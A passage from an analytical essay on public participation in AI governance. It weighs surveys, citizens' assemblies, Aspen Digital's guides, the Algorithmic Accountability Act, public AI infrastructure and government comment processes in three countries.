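The call for responses mentioned "communities on the frontlines of global challenges", but the team addressed it to food security professionals and practitioners. Although 35 respondents claimed expertise in traditional food systems and community-based initiatives, the team did not specifically seek out hungry people. Aspen Digital acknowledges that many perspectives were missing and offers to help other communities repeat the survey. *No one has to lose*, an article from the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, an agricultural research organization, sets a higher standard, arguing that inclusive AI governance must be designed "with farmers, not for them".

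Organizers of citizens' assemblies choose members by lot, adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population, and give members time to hear evidence and argue before they vote. In 2026 a global assembly on food and climate brought together 105 people from more than 60 countries and territories, with a slight tilt toward the Global South and more vulnerable places. They included a member of the Wayúu people from one of the hungriest parts of Colombia and a woman who grows maize on a small plot in Uganda. They met by video twice a week for seven weeks, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026).

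The assembly was about the same size as the survey, but each member spent 42 hours on it, while working group members spent about ten and survey respondents filled in a short questionnaire. The extra time seems to have mattered. Support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points during the discussions, a change that couldn't be measured by asking only for people's first reactions. All 22 final recommendations passed with at least 85 percent support. Rich Wilson, who wrote the account, is an officer of the Iswe Foundation and advocates such assemblies. He takes the shift as proof that people reach these positions on their own when they have time and evidence, but it could also reflect which experts the members heard.

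Choosing participants by lot improves the selection of people consulted, but it doesn't make anyone act on their recommendations. Wilson himself writes that whether governments listen is "up to them", so the assembly may rank no higher than the survey on Arnstein's ladder. Results elsewhere have varied. He credits Irish assemblies with breaking the deadlock on same-sex marriage and abortion, while a French climate assembly produced 149 proposals, several of which are now law. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Food + Democracy* project is working with groups in France, Ireland and Switzerland to trace how citizens' recommendations on food enter policy.

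An assembly would also be a poor way to design a dataset, because most people chosen by lot don't know, as practitioners do, which land records exist and which of them are wrong. But an assembly could do well at deciding which of several closely ranked strategies should come first, a question the survey left open. That decision depends on values as much as expertise, and people who live with hunger have a strong claim to a say in it. Aspen Digital could put the top six strategies to such a group and promise beforehand either to follow its choice or to explain publicly why not. The promise would require little of Aspen Digital and would give participants some of the assurance that Arnstein found missing from surveys.

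## What people need in order to take part

A promise to explain a decision is useful only to people who can judge the explanation. Cavello's team publishes guides meant to help people do that. Cavello has also backed a bill that would make companies examine their automated decisions, and has helped a movement to make AI a public good. These efforts give people different kinds of power, and some give very little.

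### Knowledge

Aspen Digital's *Benchmarks 101* (2025), which Cavello produced with five others, is a ten-page guide for journalists, educators, policymakers and other members of the public who come across claims about what AI can do. The guide encourages readers to ask what a benchmark measures, who made it and why, and what it leaves out. It also suggests looking at the sample questions, because one chemistry benchmark might score predictions of chemical models while another is a quiz on lab safety.

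The guide's most useful example is about skin cancer. Melanomas look different on light and dark skin. Many leading dermatology models score highly on a widely used set of skin images. But when researchers tested popular models on a benchmark that separates results by skin tone, the models did significantly worse on darker skin. A hospital manager who knows this can ask a vendor for results by skin tone before buying.

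The vendor can still refuse to answer. The hospital can then spend its money elsewhere and a journalist can report the refusal, but a patient may not even know that the clinic uses the software. Careful reading would not have revealed the problem, because finding it took researchers with a different benchmark. The guide helps people ask better questions, but someone still has to produce the evidence, and someone has to be able to demand it.

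*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) is a handbook for a narrower audience of policymakers, legislative staff, regulators, advocates and lawyers. Cavello edited it with Nicholas Garcia and Eleanor Tursman and wrote one of its chapters. It sorts legal definitions of AI into four families, because drafters often copy wording from older laws without seeing the assumptions behind it.

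Garcia's introduction says the handbook is timely because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Vague wording has therefore become riskier, but Garcia goes too far when he writes that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies, since it can still delegate that job explicitly.

Suppose a large landlord scores rental applicants in a spreadsheet, and a trained employee reviews each score along with the rest of the file and has the authority to overrule it. California's 2025 privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they would not cover this spreadsheet. The 2022 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act would, because it covers any computation whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". A tenants' group can influence a bill by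 pushing for better wording while it is still a draft, but only if the group has someone to read the draft and notice this kind of difference.

Aspen Digital reports that staff from 11 congressional offices and committees took part in a panel on the handbook in March 2026. Cavello, who had written the chapter on Senator Wyden's bill, was a panelist, and Wyden's office sponsored the event. The setting was therefore not entirely neutral for discussing that bill, although the panel also included Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

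### Legal rights

Wyden introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019 and has reintroduced revised versions several times. Cavello's work in his office included algorithmic accountability, according to TechCongress, which placed them there, but they did not necessarily draft the bill.

Cavello expressed support for the bill in a September 17, 2023 post titled "Why I'm (Still) Hyped About the Algorithmic Accountability Act". Their handbook chapter explains why the 2022 revision covers the whole decision-making process as well as the software. Even software that works correctly can do harm, because a company can use it to speed up and spread a process that was already unfair. Software can also hide who made a decision, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

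Senator Ron Wyden's office gives the example of a system that denied people pain medication because it wrongly counted their pets' prescriptions as their own. Testing the software might have caught the mix-up. Examining the whole process would also have meant asking how a patient in pain could get the decision changed.

The current version of the bill, U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), would require large companies to assess the automated systems behind "critical decisions", such as those about jobs, housing, loans, education and health care, both before and after putting them into use. Companies would also have to check whether a system works less well for people of a particular race, sex or age, or with a particular disability. If they found that serious harm was likely, they would have to try to eliminate or reduce it.

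The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, would write the detailed rules and enforce them. Companies would send it a summary report before launching a new system and another every year. The FTC would treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices, and state attorneys general could also sue. The bill would add 75 staff, 50 of them in a new Bureau of Technology. It would also give the FTC two years to write the rules and companies another two before the rules took effect, so people might wait four years for any benefit.

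The FTC would also run a searchable public website showing which companies automate which critical decisions. Where possible, each entry would list the data sources and performance measures, and link to any page on how to contest a decision. Someone refused a loan could find out whether the bank automates such decisions and where to appeal.

That only helps if the bank accepts appeals. The bill is stronger on information than on individual rights. Companies would have to assess how far they give people notice, a way to opt out and a way to appeal, but they would not have to offer any of these. The bill also would not give the person who was refused the loan a right to sue.

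It would, however, require companies to "meaningfully consult" their own staff and independent outsiders, such as representatives of affected groups, as often as necessary. But the duty applies only "to the extent possible", and affected groups are just one example in a list that also includes technology experts. The permitted methods range from participatory design, in which people help shape the system, to asking for feedback. Unless the FTC wrote stricter rules, a company that talked mostly to experts could probably argue that it had complied.

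A less prominent clause, which may matter more, would require companies to record which recommendations they used, which they didn't, and why. This resembles the promise to explain that would make the food security project more accountable, but the public would not see the explanation. The summary report to the FTC must name the people consulted, but it need not include their advice or the company's reasons for rejecting it. The bill also states that companies need not disclose the rest of the assessment. The FTC might still obtain it in an investigation, but a tenants' group that advised a company would have no right to learn what the company did with its advice. Congress could fix this by requiring companies to publish their reasons in the repository.

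Even with that change, the bill would leave out many of the decisions people most want to influence. It regulates companies, so it would not apply to a city using software to rank public housing applicants. It also covers systems that a company has built or plans to use, and the company would still choose what to build.

Cavello also points out that the bill never defines "decision", and a clever lawyer might argue that the word refers to something that happens in a person's mind. Cavello suggests revisiting the wording because of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The wording matters more now that agents do so much ordinary work.

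None of this is law. The Senate bill went to committee on the day Wyden introduced it, June 25, 2025, and LegiScan's tracking page, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), lists no action since. Congresswoman Yvette Clarke's office (2025) announced a House version that September, and it also went to committee. Both bills have only Democratic sponsors and will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

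The bill has had some influence anyway. Cavello's chapter lists later policies that refer to its 2022 definition, including the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and a 2023 Senate bill on automated management of workers. But spreading the bill's vocabulary doesn't provide the enforceable rule that a person needs when they lose an apartment because of a bad score.

### Public infrastructure

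People would depend less on companies' answers if they had an alternative to companies' AI. This is part of the appeal of public AI, infrastructure meant to serve the public and be accountable to it. The Public AI Network, which connects people working on the idea, grew out of conversations at a California camp in the summer of 2023. Cavello heard about it through Metagov, where one of the founders worked.

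Aspen Digital began by interviewing people in the young network about what it needed. Many asked for help with organizing, so the team took on work such as running weekly meetings, coordinating strategy and setting agendas. Over two years it brought together more than 150 people from over 100 organizations at five in-person meetings, according to Aspen Digital's *Two Years of Public AI* (2025). The network now has over 350 members. Its launch event at the Library of Congress in August 2024 drew 79 people from more than 60 organizations.

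These figures show that the network is active, but they are little evidence of whether the public has more control over AI. Most of those who came represented organizations, and the team's account doesn't include how many of these have members who can vote out their leaders. Aspen Digital also admits that it had trouble tracking what came of the meetings, and it plans to check in with participants three to six months after future events. It cites more than 20 references to the network's white paper as a sign that the idea has spread. Those references are a reasonable measure of influence among researchers and advocates, who are the most likely to write them.

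Public ownership wouldn't guarantee people a say either. A state could own a large computing cluster and let a committee of professors decide who may use it. Residents would have paid for the cluster but would have no more say over its use than over a private company's. They could vote the government out, but few people choose a governor based on how the state runs a computing cluster.

California may do better. In September 2025 it passed a law to establish CalCompute, public computing infrastructure to be governed by a consortium. Aspen Digital writes that the consortium will include academics, technologists, public interest advocates and labor organizations for affected workers. The labor seats are promising because unions, unlike invited experts, can answer to the workers they represent. The power of those seats will depend on who fills them, how many votes they carry and whether the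 consortium can decide what the computers are used for.

Public AI could also help people who never attend a meeting. If a school district could run a good public model, it could reject a company's terms without giving up AI altogether. Economists call this exit, as opposed to voice. The threat of exit is credible only if the public model is good enough to use, and keeping it that good would take steady funding because commercial models are improving so quickly.

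Aspen Digital says its work on public AI now focuses on accountability through the benchmark project, which it describes as "putting the public in the driver's seat". That description overstates the public's role, because food practitioners ranked the priorities and a group of experts then took over.

### When governments asked for comments

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined what happened when three governments invited the public to comment on AI. The US asked about AI models whose parameters anyone can download, Colombia about a national AI roadmap, and Australia about responsible AI. Aaronson and Moreno chose these countries partly because all three published the comments they received. For each country, they sorted the respondents into groups and looked at the outreach, the background materials and any evidence that officials had used the comments.

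Few people took part. Australia received 510 submissions, or about 19 per million people. The United States received 326 and Colombia 73, roughly one per million in each. In Colombia, 57.5 percent of responses came from academia. Individuals sent 74 percent of the US comments, but Aaronson and Moreno describe the respondents as mainly insiders.

Colombia's ministry gave people nine days to respond to a draft it had released two days earlier, and at least one respondent had trouble finding it. The US agency announced its request at Washington think tanks and in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The request had nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few.

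Officials' responses were also weak. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed and said citizens' feedback had improved it. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had incorporated relevant contributions, but they found the final version kept the draft's structure and content and didn't identify any changes. The US report mentioned the consultation but didn't show how the comments had affected the report.

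Aaronson and Moreno rated each government on a scale of public participation that runs from informing people to giving them the final decision. All three had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but none qualified as responsive. That rating seems harsh on Australia, the most responsive of the three, which held roundtables and a virtual town hall and then published a report linking people's concerns to planned measures. The consultation also led to a temporary advisory group on AI safeguards, but its members were experts rather than ordinary members of the public.

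Three consultations from 2023 and 2024 can't show that informing people is useless. Australia offered the most background material and the most ways to take part, and it got the most responses. But its consultation overlapped with the release of an official report on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had unlawfully used automated tools to reclaim welfare payments. Australians who had followed that scandal had reason to care about automated decisions without reading any background material.

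The study casts more doubt on the idea that officials will listen if people are informed and have open channels. Aaronson and Moreno cite OECD research in which, on average, only 32 percent of people thought their government would be likely to adopt views expressed in a public consultation. People who expect officials to ignore them have good reason not to answer 52 sub-questions, however well they understand AI. Aaronson and Moreno recommend better AI education, wider publicity and regular online town halls, but these would do more to increase participation than to make officials act on what they hear. They also rightly tell governments to be responsive, but this advice gives officials no new reason to respond.

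Cavello's approach has the same imbalance. The guides and the network are already in place, while the bill that would require companies to record why they rejected people's advice is stuck in committee. Even if Congress passed it, the FTC would write the rules through a public comment process much like the American one in the study. The bill would also require the FTC to consult advocates for affected communities, which should help. But few tenants, patients or job applicants read the *Federal Register*, so FTC staff would still have to seek them out.
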